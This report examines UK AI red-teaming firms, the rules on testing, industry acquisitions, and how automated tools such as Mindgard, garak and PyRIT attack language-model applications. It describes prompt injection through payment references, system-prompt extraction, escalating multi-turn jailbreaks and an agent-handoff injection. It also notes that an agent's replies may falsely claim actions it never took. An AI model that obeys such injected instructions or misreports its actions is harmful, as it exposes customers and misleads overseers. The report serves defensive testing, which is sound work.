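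The total also depends heavily on one company. Mindgard's £22.2m Series A in August 2026 equals about 47% of the £47.4m that CyberASAP's participants had raised by February. Mindgard graduated in 2023, so that total probably already includes its first two rounds, worth about £9.5m. If so, the other 41 companies had raised at most about £0.9m each on average. Most of these firms are small, so a bank that buys testing from one should ask whether it has enough money to keep the service running.

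None of the 14 teams in CyberASAP's newest group, described in its *Demo Day Programme* (2026), sells tests of AI systems as Mindgard does. Several use AI to detect things such as ransomware, money laundering or undeclared AI-generated adverts. Edinburgh's team, Cairnlytics, rates the risk that open-source software will become unmaintained or compromised, and Ulster University's DroneSentinel protects drones from hijacked signals. Lancaster's team, Photarix, makes light sources for quantum-secure communication.

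### Academic founders without a proven spin-out

Holistic AI sells red-teaming, but its status as a spin-out is doubtful. Its founders, Adriano Koshiyama and Emre Kazim, met at UCL in 2018, according to International Curators Forum's *Emre Kazim*, which calls the company a start-up. Holistic AI's *Our Foundation* says it "began at University College London", which leaves open whether it took any IP from the university. If it did not, and the founders were UCL staff when they set it up, HESA would class it as a staff start-up. A licence or assignment of IP from UCL would show that it is a spin-out, but neither the company nor UCL appears to have announced one.

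Holistic AI, founded in 2020, mainly sells AI governance software, which helps large firms list the AI systems they use, assess the risks and follow the relevant rules. AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) lists red-teaming among the company's products, along with system audits and risk management. The audits predate the current interest in language models. *Holistic AI*, an entry on the UK government's website, describes checks on fairness, transparency and how a system handles adversarial threats or data unlike its training data. Mozilla Ventures (2024) announced an investment in the company but did not give the sum.

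Holistic AI has published more detail about its attacks than CybPass has. In 2025 it and UCL researchers entered an OpenAI contest to find flaws in GPT-OSS-20B, a model that anyone can download. Holistic AI (2025) reported that their entry was among ten winners from over 600 submissions. The team compared attacks on the model alone with attacks on the model working as an agent. In one test, the attacker inserted an instruction when the main agent handed a task to a second agent. This attack succeeded 67% of the time, but never on the model alone.

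Holistic AI concluded that firms should test whole agents. The result is good evidence that testing only the model can miss flaws, because the same model resisted the attack in only one of the two settings. The percentage is weaker evidence, since the announcement omits the number of attempts and a contest entry naturally features the team's most striking attack. The partnership also shows that Holistic AI still has research ties to UCL, whatever its legal origin.

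Trent AI is a clearer case of a company that has a professor but no known university IP. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent security startup Trent AI launches with $13M in funding* (2026) reports that three former Amazon Web Services engineers founded it in London in 2025. One of them, Neil Lawrence, is a professor of machine learning at Cambridge and the company's chief scientist. The investors include Cambridge Innovation Capital, but its investment doesn't show that the company received university IP. Lawrence may have brought only his expertise, or knowledge from his years at Amazon. Without evidence of a licence from Cambridge, it would be wrong to count Trent AI as a Cambridge spin-out.

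Trent AI's product overlaps with red-teaming. Its software uses AI agents to search a customer's agents for weaknesses, including in their code, the tools they use and the computers they run on. It might find that an agent can read a sensitive database it does not need. Other agents rank the problems and propose repairs. The company says its software also simulates how an attacker could combine several weaknesses. Most of this resembles an inspection from the inside, while Mindgard's tests send hostile inputs to a running system. A bank that used Trent AI to remove an assistant's unnecessary access to customer records might still need to test whether a fraudster could talk the assistant into misusing the access that remains.

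Some other spin-outs work on trust in AI but don't sell red-teaming. Mind Foundry, which two Oxford professors spun out in 2016, builds AI with an insurance group. The University of Oxford's *Oxford spinout opens R&D lab to apply AI to global issues* (2023) says its products help organisations use AI more responsibly. EthicAI's *Cambridge spinout launches new tool to boost confidence in AI* describes a platform from a company that began in a Cambridge research centre on the future of intelligence. Seclea, which received early support from Royal Holloway, also sells a platform for responsible AI. Logos Research, another Imperial spin-out, wants to prove that AI-written code is correct, according to Silverman's *Logos Research plans to make AI reasoning trustworthy in high-stakes environments*. Its aim resembles Safe Intelligence's, but it checks the code a model writes rather than the model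 itself. There are probably others, since the press can take years to notice a new spin-out.

### What the universities take

On average, universities still take a larger stake in software spin-outs than the 10% maximum that the government's 2023 review recommended. Imperial and Cambridge did not state their stakes when they announced their spin-outs' progress, and CybPass has not published Sheffield's.

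The review's case for small stakes was based on what founders build after they leave, and it only partly applies to Safe Intelligence. The company's verification tools build on decades of research by Lomuscio, much of it done at Imperial, so the university has a stronger claim to a return on them. The company developed Spec27 years after the spin-out, and that product does not need the mathematics of verification. A fixed share gives Imperial the same fraction of both products.

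Cambridge contributed more than IP to Trismik. Cambridge Enterprise began supporting Collier's idea in 2022, and in 2024 it awarded the team £97,000 and helped with a first version of the software. Trismik signed a licence in May 2025, about four months after its incorporation, and Cambridge Enterprise Ventures then joined the £2m investment round. Any stake that Cambridge holds may therefore combine shares received for the IP with shares it bought, and a founder comparing universities should ask about the two separately.

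### The companies compared

The table gives each company's main method and the funding it has announced. Vsquared Ventures had invested in Safe Intelligence before the seed round, so the company's total funding is higher than the figure shown.

| University | Company | Method | What it tests | Money raised | Sells red-teaming? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lancaster | Mindgard | Automated attacks | AI models, agents and applications | Nearly £32m in three rounds | Yes, as its main business |
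| Sheffield | CybPass | Threat analysis, automated attacks and compliance evidence | AI in cars, aircraft and robots | Not disclosed | Yes, as part of AI assurance |
| Imperial | Safe Intelligence | Formal verification; generated test cases for language models | Image and tabular models; language-model applications and agents since 2026 | £4.15m seed round | Partly, through Spec27's security tests |
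| Cambridge | Trismik | Adaptive evaluation | Language models | £2m (£2.2m according to its chief executive) | No |
| UCL (spin-out status unproven) | Holistic AI | Governance software, audits and attacks | Companies' AI systems, including language models and agents | Not disclosed | Yes, as part of a governance platform |
| None shown (Cambridge professor as chief scientist) | Trent AI | Scans of code, tools and access, with simulated attack paths | AI agents and the code they write | $13m seed round | Something near it |

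## Who buys AI red-teaming, and what are they required to do?

In December 2024 Garraghan told TechCrunch that Mindgard's customers were large enterprises, professional red-teamers and penetration testers, and AI start-ups that have to show their own customers that they manage AI risks. All three groups can use the same software, but they need different things from its reports.

### What each buyer wants

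Managers at an enterprise such as the bank need to know whether its assistant is safe before they decide to launch it. Its engineers need a list of flaws ranked by severity, with the messages that caused each one, so they can decide what to repair first, reproduce each failure and check the repair.

Professional testers put their own names on the report. A consultancy hired by a bank might use red-teaming software to send thousands of routine attacks, so that its staff can study how a fraudster would exploit that bank. The consultancy needs the raw results because it has to discard false alarms and explain the rest to its client.

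An AI start-up buys a red-teaming report mainly to show it to somebody else. For example, a bank's security department may want evidence of testing before the bank signs a contract for software that summarises customers' complaints. The start-up selling the software would like a short report from an outside tester that lists few flaws. Because the start-up pays the tester and can often choose which version to test and which results to pass on, the bank should ask for the date of the test, the version tested, the limits of the test and any flaws that remain.

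Sellers' claims are a poor guide to how many firms test their AI. When CrowdStrike (2026), a large American security company, announced that it was buying a testing firm, its chief executive, George Kurtz, said most organisations had no way to find flaws in their AI before it was in production, but he cited no survey. OpenAI (2026) said over 25% of Fortune 500 companies trust the tools of Promptfoo, a testing firm it was buying. That figure could include companies where a single engineer tried the free version.

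### The UK Code and the ETSI standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) contains the main British rules on AI security, and it is voluntary. It covers developers, who create or adapt AI systems, and system operators, who deploy them. The bank is an operator, and probably also a developer because it adapts a rented model. The Code does not cover academics whose systems will never be deployed, and is unlikely to cover firms that sell models without developing or deploying them.

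Developers who follow the Code must security-test whatever they release, and operators must test a system before deploying it. The government also recommends using "independent security testers with technical skills relevant to their AI systems". It advises developers to treat a major update as a new version and test again, which favours companies that sell automated tests. The Code does not use the term "red-teaming". It requires systems to be able to withstand "adversarial AI attacks", but a firm could meet the testing provisions with an ordinary penetration test and a model evaluation.

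A contract can make a voluntary code binding. Under the Code, a firm that uses an outside provider must investigate that provider and should make sure it follows the Code too. If the bank adopts the Code, the start-up with the complaints software may have to follow it to win the bank's business.

Data protection law does apply to the bank. Article 32 of the UK GDPR requires firms to secure personal data with appropriate measures, which can include regular security tests, but it does not mention AI or adversarial testing.

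The British government wrote the Code partly as a draft for an international standard, and took it to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), one of three bodies that the EU recognises as writers of European standards. ETSI (2025) published a first version that April, with 13 principles and 72 more detailed provisions. ETSI (2026) announced the full European standard, EN 304 223, the following January. techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, confirms in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* that the standard builds on the Code.

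National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it, according to ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026). Firms can still choose whether to follow it. Estonia's catalogue entry for the standard lists no directive or regulation behind it, so following it probably doesn't automatically count as complying with EU law. The standard shares the Code's testing principle and defines "adversarial attack", but it doesn't define red-teaming. ETSI has also written a companion document on how to check whether a system conforms, which could give buyers and testers an agreed basis for a report.

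### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding and can apply to a British firm that sells an AI system in the EU or whose system's output is used there. Its strictest rules for applications cover "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. A feature that scores loan applicants would be high-risk, but an assistant that only answers questions about payments would not.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it before release, against measures and thresholds set in advance. Article 15 requires the system to resist attackers who try to change its behaviour or output, and lists attacks including corrupted training data, deceptive inputs and attempts to extract confidential information. Neither article explicitly requires adversarial testing, though a provider would struggle to show that a system resists attacks without it. For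 most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including credit scoring, providers check their own compliance, so the Act does not require a bank to hire a company like Mindgard.

The EU has also postponed these duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. These are delays of 16 months and one year, respectively. The postponement makes testing companies' sales pitch somewhat less urgent.

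Article 55 of the Act explicitly requires the makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to evaluate their models and to conduct and document adversarial tests. This duty has applied to companies such as OpenAI since August 2025. A bank that rents one of these models does not take on the duty merely by adding instructions and account records.

| Rule | Binding? | Whom it covers | Does it name adversarial testing? |
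|---|---|---|---|
| UK Code of Practice | No, unless a contract includes it | Firms that develop or deploy AI systems | No. It includes security tests and recommends independent testers |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | No, unless a contract or law includes it | Firms throughout the AI supply chain | It defines adversarial attacks, but not red-teaming |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Mainly providers of the systems | No. It requires tests and resistance to attacks |
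| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Yes, since August 2025 | Makers of the models | Yes |

### What OWASP and MITRE ATLAS labels show

Sellers often label the flaws they find with categories from OWASP's list of risks or MITRE ATLAS's catalogue of attacks. For example, if a test shows that a fraudster can hide an instruction to a bank's AI assistant in a payment reference, the OWASP label would be prompt injection, and the ATLAS label would describe how the attacker delivered the instruction. If the assistant could also move money but didn't need to, OWASP's "excessive agency" would apply as well, and the bank's engineers would know to reduce the assistant's permissions.

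The labels let the bank compare reports from two suppliers who use different names for the same flaw, and sort the findings by the team that has to fix them. An auditor who has never seen the supplier's software can also recognise the categories. CrowdStrike says Dreadnode, the firm it is buying, labels its findings with both lists and with the AI risk management framework from NIST, the US standards body. ETSI cites ATLAS's countermeasures and a different OWASP publication, the AI Exchange, as useful background, but a firm can conform to the standard without using either.

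An OWASP label does not show how serious a flaw is. Prompt injection includes both an injected instruction that makes the assistant answer in rhyme and one that makes it freeze a customer's card. The labels also do not show how thoroughly the supplier tested each category. If a tool sends 1,000 attacks, of which 991 are prompt injections and one belongs to each of the other nine OWASP categories, the supplier can truthfully report that it tested all ten, although a single failed attempt is almost no evidence that the system is secure in that category.

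Users can also reclassify findings in Dreadnode's software and adjust their severity, with a written reason, and the software then recalculates the summary. A tester can use this to remove false alarms, but a manager who wants to launch on time could use it to make a report look better, so the bank should read the reasons as well as the totals.

### Free tools

Companies that sell red-teaming compete with free software. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists ten open-source tools and six commercial platforms, including Mindgard's. It compares their licences, releases and stated features without testing the tools.

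Several of the free tools come from large organisations or now belong to one. NVIDIA's garak scans a model for jailbreaks, prompt injection and leaks. Microsoft's PyRIT lets security teams write their own multi-message attacks. Promptfoo combines evaluation with red-teaming and can run each time developers change an application. Inspect, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is mainly for evaluating models and agents, so it competes less directly with Mindgard.

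Red-teaming tools don't always require a specialist. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026), written for the software company Red Hat, shows developers how to run a first scan of an internal chatbot on hardware they already own. A small firm might reasonably stop there, at least until its chatbot handles customers' data.

Prices are hard to compare because few commercial suppliers publish them. Of the six in Agent Security Index's comparison, only Enkrypt AI does. It offers a free plan, paid plans up to $1,499 a month, and a custom enterprise plan. Mindgard publishes no prices. Promptfoo's free edition allows up to 10,000 probes, or test messages, a month, which may be enough for a firm with one simple assistant.

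Free tools still take staff time, because someone has to connect the tool to the bank's application, choose suitable attacks, check the results and keep everything current. A paid product can take over some of this work. Mindgard can also draw on Lancaster's research, although anyone can add an attack to a free tool once the researchers publish it. A company that sells testing can also act as the outside tester that the UK Code recommends, which the bank doesn't get if its own engineers run garak.

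### Larger companies buy the testers

Larger companies are buying independent suppliers. Zscaler, an American cloud security company, announced on 3 November 2025 that it had bought SPLX. Zscaler (2025) said SPLX's software could run more than 5,000 simulated attacks, and that it would combine the software with Zscaler's existing guardrails.

OpenAI announced its agreement to buy Promptfoo on 9 March 2026. It planned to build Promptfoo's tests into Frontier, its platform for companies that create and run AI agents, and promised to continue the open-source project. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that the terms were not public. The deal was still subject to conditions then, but by November Agent Security Index listed Promptfoo as part of OpenAI.

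CrowdStrike signed an agreement to buy Dreadnode on 3 November 2026 and announced the plan on its blog. The companies expect to complete the deal in the quarter ending 31 January 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike buys Fiddler, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026). CrowdStrike did not disclose the price, but the Wall Street Journal estimated it at about $95m, according to Asianet Newsable's *CrowdStrike To Reportedly Buy AI Security Startups For $495M*.

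If that deal closes, larger companies will own three of the six commercial platforms in the comparison, counting Enkrypt AI, which the software company Anaconda said in August 2026 it was buying. Mindgard, Adversa AI and Gray Swan would remain independent. The new owners can offer testing to customers who already use their other products, which a company of Mindgard's size cannot match. A similar purchase could also give Mindgard's investors a way to sell their shares.

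### Independence under a new owner

The UK Code recommends independent testers but does not define independence. If a bank builds its assistant on Frontier and tests it with Promptfoo, the test comes from outside the bank, but OpenAI supplies both the test and the platform, and perhaps also the model. OpenAI has a commercial interest in a good result, and it decides which attacks Frontier runs by default and how to present the findings. The same conflict of interest affects a customer who wants to compare OpenAI's model with a competitor's.

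However, OpenAI also loses money and reputation if its customers' agents fail, and developers will probably test more often if the tests are already in the platform. Promptfoo's core is still open source, so outsiders can inspect its attacks, add their own or continue the project separately if OpenAI neglects it. They can't do the same with the parts that OpenAI keeps private.

Security companies have a different conflict, because they sell defences as well as tests. CrowdStrike has sold AI Red Team Services since 2024, and it agreed to buy Pangea, whose software protects the messages that go into AI models (CrowdStrike, 2025). When Dreadnode finds a weakness, CrowdStrike plans to turn it into a recommended rule for Falcon Guardian, its product for protecting AI while it runs. This could help customers block flaws sooner, but it could also steer them towards another CrowdStrike filter when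 the better fix is to remove a permission the assistant never needed.

CrowdStrike also plans to use Dreadnode's test data to improve its own security models. That is sensible, but it makes later tests harder to interpret, because a defence trained on the same attacks used to test it may score well and still miss attacks outside that set. A bank that buys both the defence and the testing from one company should have somebody else test the defence, using attacks the company did not supply.

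No model developer or large security company owns Mindgard, which gives it an advantage with buyers who care about independence. But it depends on income from the firms whose products it tests, and a start-up that needs a clean report may not return to a tester that is too thorough. Mindgard's independence could also end if its shareholders accept a takeover offer. A bank that chooses Mindgard for its independence could ask for a contract that lets it leave if the owner changes, and could keep copies of the attacks and results so that a new tester can repeat the attacks.

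## How does an automated red-teaming tool test a language model?

An automated red-teaming tool connects to an application, identifies what the application can do, sends it hostile messages and determines which succeed. It then reports the failures and repeats the attacks after engineers make repairs. Mindgard sells its software as an online service, so outsiders can read the documentation but cannot see most of the code. NVIDIA and Microsoft publish the code of their free tools, garak and PyRIT, which work in much the same way.

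### Connecting to the assistant

According to Mindgard's *Prerequisites*, a customer needs a running copy of its AI system and an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. For the bank, this would be the interface its mobile app uses to pass customers' messages to the assistant. The bank's engineers give Mindgard the web address, a key if the interface requires one, a template for the requests, and the place in each response where the answer appears.

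Mindgard's *testing via cli* describes a check that sends the application a harmless greeting and confirms that it replies. Mindgard tells customers not to continue until this works, because a test can run to the end even if the application could not process any of the requests. The customer could then mistake error messages for refusals.

The bank could also connect the tool directly to the model it rents and paste in its own instructions. This is easier, but it leaves out the filters, account records and tools. OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends sending attacks through the application's own interface, with the same model version, instructions, tools and permissions that customers will use. The safest place to run these attacks is a private copy with invented customers, because a successful attack on the live assistant could freeze a real person's card.

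### Mapping what it can read and do

Attackers usually explore a system before they attack it, which security testers call reconnaissance. Mindgard's *cli reference* lists commands that try to identify the guardrail, extract the operator's instructions and discover which tools the model can use. The commands for instructions and tools have a stronger setting that is meant to get past guardrails and sends about 100 to 150 extra requests. Mindgard (2026) announced the reconnaissance feature in March and said it also maps integrations and external services.

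The tool can then base its attacks on what it has found. If the bank's assistant reveals that it can freeze cards, the next attacks can try to make it freeze one. Mindgard's *AI Attack Library* contrasts this approach with products that "blindly fire prompts" and claims that it finds serious flaws faster, but gives no figures.

The bank's engineers already know which tools they connected, so reconnaissance mostly shows them what a stranger could learn by chatting. Reconnaissance can also miss a tool that the assistant never mentions. OWASP therefore recommends listing every tool, data source and place where outside text can enter before testing begins. The bank's list would include the chat window, payment references and help pages, and each needs its own attacks.

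### Choosing goals

A goal is something the attacker wants to achieve, such as seeing another customer's balance. Mindgard's *testing via web* offers ready-made goals for particular industries, and the finance set covers fraud and money laundering. The bank can also state a rule that the assistant must not break, and Mindgard's software will write messages (15 by default) that try to break it. Customers can instead upload a file of 3 to 1,000 of their own messages.

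OWASP suggests setting aside, but not deleting, attacks whose success the firm would accept, in case circumstances change. The bank might not care if someone gets its assistant to write a poem, for example, but it should add goals that matter only to a bank. Each goal needs a clear test of success, so "get the record for account B while logged in as customer A" is better than "make the assistant misbehave", which is too vague to judge.

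### Four ways to generate attacks

The simplest method is to replay an attack library, a collection of known attacks. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, describe a tool that groups its attacks into probes, each aimed at one kind of weakness, and can send thousands of messages in a run. Replaying takes little compute because it needs no second model, and it lets the bank compare this month's results with last month's. But it misses attacks that aren't in the library, and the model's maker may have trained the model to refuse well-known ones. Derczynski and colleagues warn that following a set plan can make an audit brittle.

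Mindgard's *See Beyond the Prompt* calls the company's library the largest and says it covers thousands of attack scenarios. Such totals are hard to compare because suppliers may differ on whether a reworded attack counts as a separate one.

A tool can also vary the stored attacks by paraphrasing a message, translating it, or changing its tone or encoding. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) also converts text to images or speech. These variations test whether a guardrail recognises the meaning of a request or only its usual wording.

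Variation greatly increases the number of messages. If the bank starts with 200 stored attacks and the tool sends ten versions of each five times, that makes 10,000 messages. At 60 a minute, they take nearly three hours to send, and the bank pays for every reply. Some versions may be so garbled that the model cannot understand them, and their failure is not evidence that its defences work. OWASP adds that withstanding these variations mainly rules out casual mischief, since serious attackers have access to the same tools.

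Another approach is to have a second language model converse with the assistant. Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks* explains how PyRIT does this. The attacking model writes a message, the assistant replies, and a scoring program checks whether the attack has reached its goal. If it has not, the attacking model uses the reply to write its next message, and this repeats until the attack succeeds or reaches a limit. One version begins with harmless questions and escalates gradually. When the assistant refuses, the software removes the failed step from the attacking model's memory and tries a different message.

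Lopez Munoz and colleagues tried this on Gandalf, a game in which a chatbot guards a password and its defences improve over ten levels. PyRIT, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the messages, extracted the passwords from levels 1 to 4. This shows that the method works against weak defences, but it is poor evidence of how well it would work against strong ones.

Testing with whole conversations suits the bank's assistant, because its customers normally send several messages. OWASP warns that a system that resists single messages may still fail later in a conversation. But a ten-message attack needs ten messages from the attacking model, ten replies from the assistant and up to ten verdicts. Commercial models may also refuse to write attacks, so Microsoft recommends an attacking model without content filters. The conversations differ from run to run, which makes results harder to compare over time.

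The remaining method is to search by score. The software writes several messages, scores each reply by how close it came to the goal, keeps the best messages and writes new versions of them. Dreadnode's *Using the CLI* describes a search with separate target, attacker and judge models, which by default stops after 15 rounds or when the score reaches 0.9. If the software kept the best two messages in each round and wrote three new versions of each, it would send 90 messages for one goal over 15 rounds.

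A search can find wordings that no person would think of, but it needs a useful score. If the assistant gives the same short refusal every time, the scores don't show which message came closest. The search may also produce messages that fool the judge instead of the assistant. Some searches use the model's internal numbers, which a bank that rents its model does not have, but Derczynski and colleagues note that attacks found this way transfer well to other models.

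Strands Agents, a toolkit for building and testing agents, advises developers to run several methods and compare them, because the type of risk does not reliably predict which method will work. Mindgard's documented commands cover stored attacks and conversations, including one conversation that escalates gradually and another that uses role play.

### Sending the attacks

The tool can type most attacks into the chat window, but a fraudster can put an attack in a payment reference without opening the chat. To test this, the bank needs a program that makes a test payment with the attack in its reference, asks the assistant for a summary of recent payments and returns the answer. OWASP notes that testers may have to build an interface like this so that the attack takes the same route as real outside text. PyRIT can also deliver attacks by email or through a web page. Mindgard's standard setup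 inserts the attack into a request to one web address, so the bank's engineers would probably have to write the payment program themselves.

The same message can fail once and succeed the next time because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so OWASP recommends running a test several times. Mindgard sends each message once unless the customer changes the setting. Its default "fast" mode, which the company recommends for a first look, also uses a small sample. Longer modes give more reliable scores but take more time and increase the customer's bill for running the model. Customers who use the command-line tool have to ask Mindgard to enable the longer modes.

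### Judging the replies

The judge is the program that decides whether an attack succeeded. The simplest kind applies a fixed rule, such as flagging any reply that contains a long number. A rule is fast and always gives the same verdict on the same reply, but it finds only what its author expected. The long-number rule would miss a balance written in words and wrongly flag the bank's own phone number.

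A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories, such as abusive and not abusive. Derczynski and colleagues use classifiers in garak alongside rules because rules do not generalise to new cases. A classifier can recognise an insult that is not on a list, but it cannot tell whether the assistant broke the bank's ban on investment advice unless someone has trained it to recognise such advice.

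A language model can judge this from a written description. Mindgard's *policy violation* describes such a judge, which compares each reply with a policy the customer writes in ordinary English. The bank could write "The assistant must never give investment advice" and have the judge flag any reply that does. Every verdict requires another call to a model, and the judge can be wrong.

The score at which an attack counts as successful also affects the result. Strands Agents' *Scoring attacks* sets this threshold at 0.3 by default, so a partial leak counts as a success. At 0.7, only substantial failures count, so the same conversations can produce a much lower attack success rate.

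The strongest test of an agent is to check what it did. If the attack's goal was to freeze a card, a program can look in the test database to see whether the card is frozen. The assistant's reply is weaker evidence, because it can contain a claim that the card was frozen when the model never used the tool, or a refusal when the model did use it. OWASP says that checking effects like these is typically more effective than scanning the model's output.

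However, the tester needs access to the bank's test database or logs, and someone has to write a check for each action. A database check also cannot detect harm done through words. If the assistant urges a customer to call a fraudster, nothing changes in the bank's records, so the tool needs a rule that looks for the planted phone number or a judge that reads the reply.

Mindgard's *Hunting AI Application Vulnerabilities With Burp* (2025) describes a check of this kind. The company tested an online shop that PortSwigger, which makes security software, had deliberately built with flaws. Mindgard's software got the shop's support chatbot to reveal its instructions, which suggested that the chatbot could run database commands. The software eventually got the chatbot to delete a customer's account, and the missing account proved that the attack had worked. But Mindgard's staff already knew the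 shop's flaws and wrote the goals to match, so the exercise demonstrated the process but did not test how well the software finds unknown flaws.

### Attack success rates

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. A tool can also report a rate per goal, which counts a goal as reached if any attempt at it succeeds. Suppose the tool makes 20 attempts at each of 50 goals against the bank's assistant, and 30 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 3%. If those successes all belong to three goals, the rate per goal is 6%, and the bank has three weaknesses that attackers can exploit half the time on average. If they belong to 30 different goals, the rate per goal is 60%, and the bank has 30 weaknesses that attackers can exploit one time in 20.

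An attack with a low success rate can still be dangerous. If it succeeds 1% of the time, the chance that 100 independent tries all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. A fraudster with a simple script could make 100 tries in a few minutes.

This calculation assumes that each try has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier tries. If the bank blocked a user after five suspicious messages, the fraudster's chance would fall to about 5% per account. The calculation is also wrong if the 1% is an average over 100 different wordings, of which one always works and the rest never do. In that case, repeating a failed wording never works, but a fraudster who tries all 100 is certain to succeed.

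If an attack works 1% of the time, an automated red-teaming tool must send it 299 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team says one reason to automate is that testing at scale helps to estimate how likely a failure is.

Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* says that the meaning of a rate depends on the number of tries allowed, the choice of test messages and the judge. For example, a supplier whose tool first succeeds on the twentieth try and then stops can truthfully report either 5% per attempt or 100% per goal. The bank can compare two suppliers' rates only if all three factors match.

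### Reporting and retesting

garak records every message, reply and verdict, and puts the successful attacks in a separate file. It also produces a summary grouped by a published list of risks, such as OWASP's. Derczynski and colleagues warn that the choice of list affects which areas look worst. Mindgard's *MITRE Atlas™ Adviser* describes a similar report, with the success rate of each attack, a log of every exchange, advice on repairs and a graph of past tests. Mindgard acknowledges that its verdicts cannot be 100% accurate, and customers can correct them.

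Both tools group failures by type of risk or attack, but one cause can produce failures of many types. The bank's report might contain 400 flagged replies in four categories, all possible because the lookup program accepts any account number. Fixing the program would prevent them all, but an engineer would have to notice the connection. OWASP advises against dismissing a severe failure just because it was rare in testing.

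After a repair, the tool sends the successful attacks again. It should also send new versions of them, because a filter that blocks only the original wording would pass the retest. Each attack needs enough repeats, because one that worked 5% of the time before the repair has a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row even if the repair did nothing.

The bank also has to send ordinary questions, because a filter that blocked every message containing the word "account" would stop many attacks but make the assistant useless. OWASP calls this positive testing and recommends using it to check that guardrails do not block too many harmless messages.

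Developers can run Mindgard automatically whenever they change the application, and set a threshold that determines when the test fails. The documentation defines this threshold as the percentage of tests that must pass, but then treats a result above it as a failure. A cautious developer would choose a high number under the first description and a low one under the second. Trying the setting on a deliberately weak system before relying on it would show which is correct.

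### Why agents need different tests

The bank's assistant can do harm through its tools as well as its replies, so testers have to examine both. An assistant with tools can change records, send letters and use the result of one action to decide on the next.

Testers can start without the model by sending requests directly to the program that controls a tool, as OWASP recommends. For example, a tester logged in to a bank as customer A could ask the lookup program for customer B's record. If the program returns it, the bank's system has a flaw, even if the assistant would have declined to show it.

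Testers also need to follow attacks through several steps. The fraudster's text could enter through a payment reference, affect the assistant's summary and end up in a letter to the customer, even though the assistant has permission for each step. If the assistant remembers past conversations, text planted today might affect a conversation next week. If an employee must approve each letter, testers can check whether urgent wording or many requests lead people to approve letters without reading them. Software can generate the requests, but the test needs real employees.

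Mindgard also distinguishes between how a model behaves and whether the application is vulnerable. A model that follows injected instructions may be harmless in an application with no tools and no untrusted text, but the same weakness is serious if the bank relies on the model to decide whose card to freeze. AppSec Santa, a directory of security tools, reports that garak has added a probe for agents' tools, so free scanners are starting to cover application weaknesses too.

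### What Mindgard says its platform does

Mindgard (2025) called its product DAST-AI. DAST stands for dynamic application security testing, or attacking a program while it runs instead of inspecting its code. This suits language models, because prompt injection appears only when the model processes text. But Mindgard's claim that DAST-AI is the "first and only" such product for AI is doubtful, since garak and PyRIT were already attacking running models in 2024. The company also says it reduces testing from months to minutes. A short scan may well take minutes, but people still need time to choose goals, check the flagged replies and make repairs.

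Mindgard's documentation supports the claim that the product automates much of the work. It lists commands for checking the connection, reconnaissance, writing goals, and running attacks with one message or several. The command-line program is on GitHub but depends on Mindgard's online platform, so outsiders can see what the product offers but not how good its attacks and judges are.

Mindgard also says it can find "shadow AI", meaning AI systems that staff use without their security team's knowledge, such as a chatbot that a bank's marketing team has connected to a list of customers. The company says it finds these systems by tracing their behaviour, connections and access. The command-line program cannot do this alone, because it needs the address of a system that the customer already knows about. Another part of the platform must do the searching, and the bank should ask which of its networks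 and accounts Mindgard would need to see.

Mindgard also sells run-time protection, which it says detects malicious activity in a live system and responds automatically. Testing and protection can complement each other, since the protection could later block an attack that succeeded in a test. But buying both from Mindgard raises the same conflict of interest as at CrowdStrike, so the bank could also run garak against the assistant with the protection switched on.

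## What flaws has Mindgard reported in AI products?

When Mindgard announced its Series A in August 2026, it said its platform had helped uncover and publicly disclose more than 150 "high-impact" flaws in widely used AI products, including ChatGPT and the code editors Cursor and Google Antigravity. Such findings are better evidence than anonymous case studies because the products' makers can confirm or deny them. But the company's own records don't support the claim as worded, and the best-known flaw on the list did not involve fooling a language model.

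### What the count includes

Mindgard had reported 156 flaws to the products' makers by late November 2026, according to *Disclosures*, a running tally on its website. Mindgard says the makers had accepted 132 of them as valid (85%) and fixed 98 (63%). The flaws affected 38 products from 24 organisations.

Mindgard marked at least 15 of the 156 flaws "Upcoming", meaning it had not yet published them. At most 141 could therefore have been public, three months after it claimed over 150 public disclosures in August. That claim appears to count private reports to makers as public.

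Six of the 15 upcoming flaws are in NVIDIA's software, five in Anyscale's, three in Joblib and one in Microsoft's. All four supply software that developers use to run, deliver or store AI models. Judging by their titles, all 15 are ordinary software faults, such as mistakes in handling memory, missing checks on who is connecting, and unsafe loading of files. Unlike these 15, the published cases include guardrail failures, leaked instructions and flaws in agents' permissions, but Mindgard's totals do not show how many of the 156 belong to each kind.

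The list also has no severity ratings, so a flaw that lets a stranger take over a server counts the same as one that gets a chatbot to recite its instructions. The August announcement counted "security and safety" flaws together, so the total can also include cases in which a model only produced offensive content.

Public registers confirm little of the total. The main one is CVE, an international list that gives each software flaw a number. In July 2026 dbugs, an online index of such flaws, credited Mindgard with one, the Cursor flaw. The true number of Mindgard's CVE entries is probably higher, because an index can miss credits and makers can register a flaw without naming the finder. Failures of a chatbot's guardrails often get no CVE number. The 132 acceptances would be stronger evidence if the makers had confirmed them in public, but most have not.

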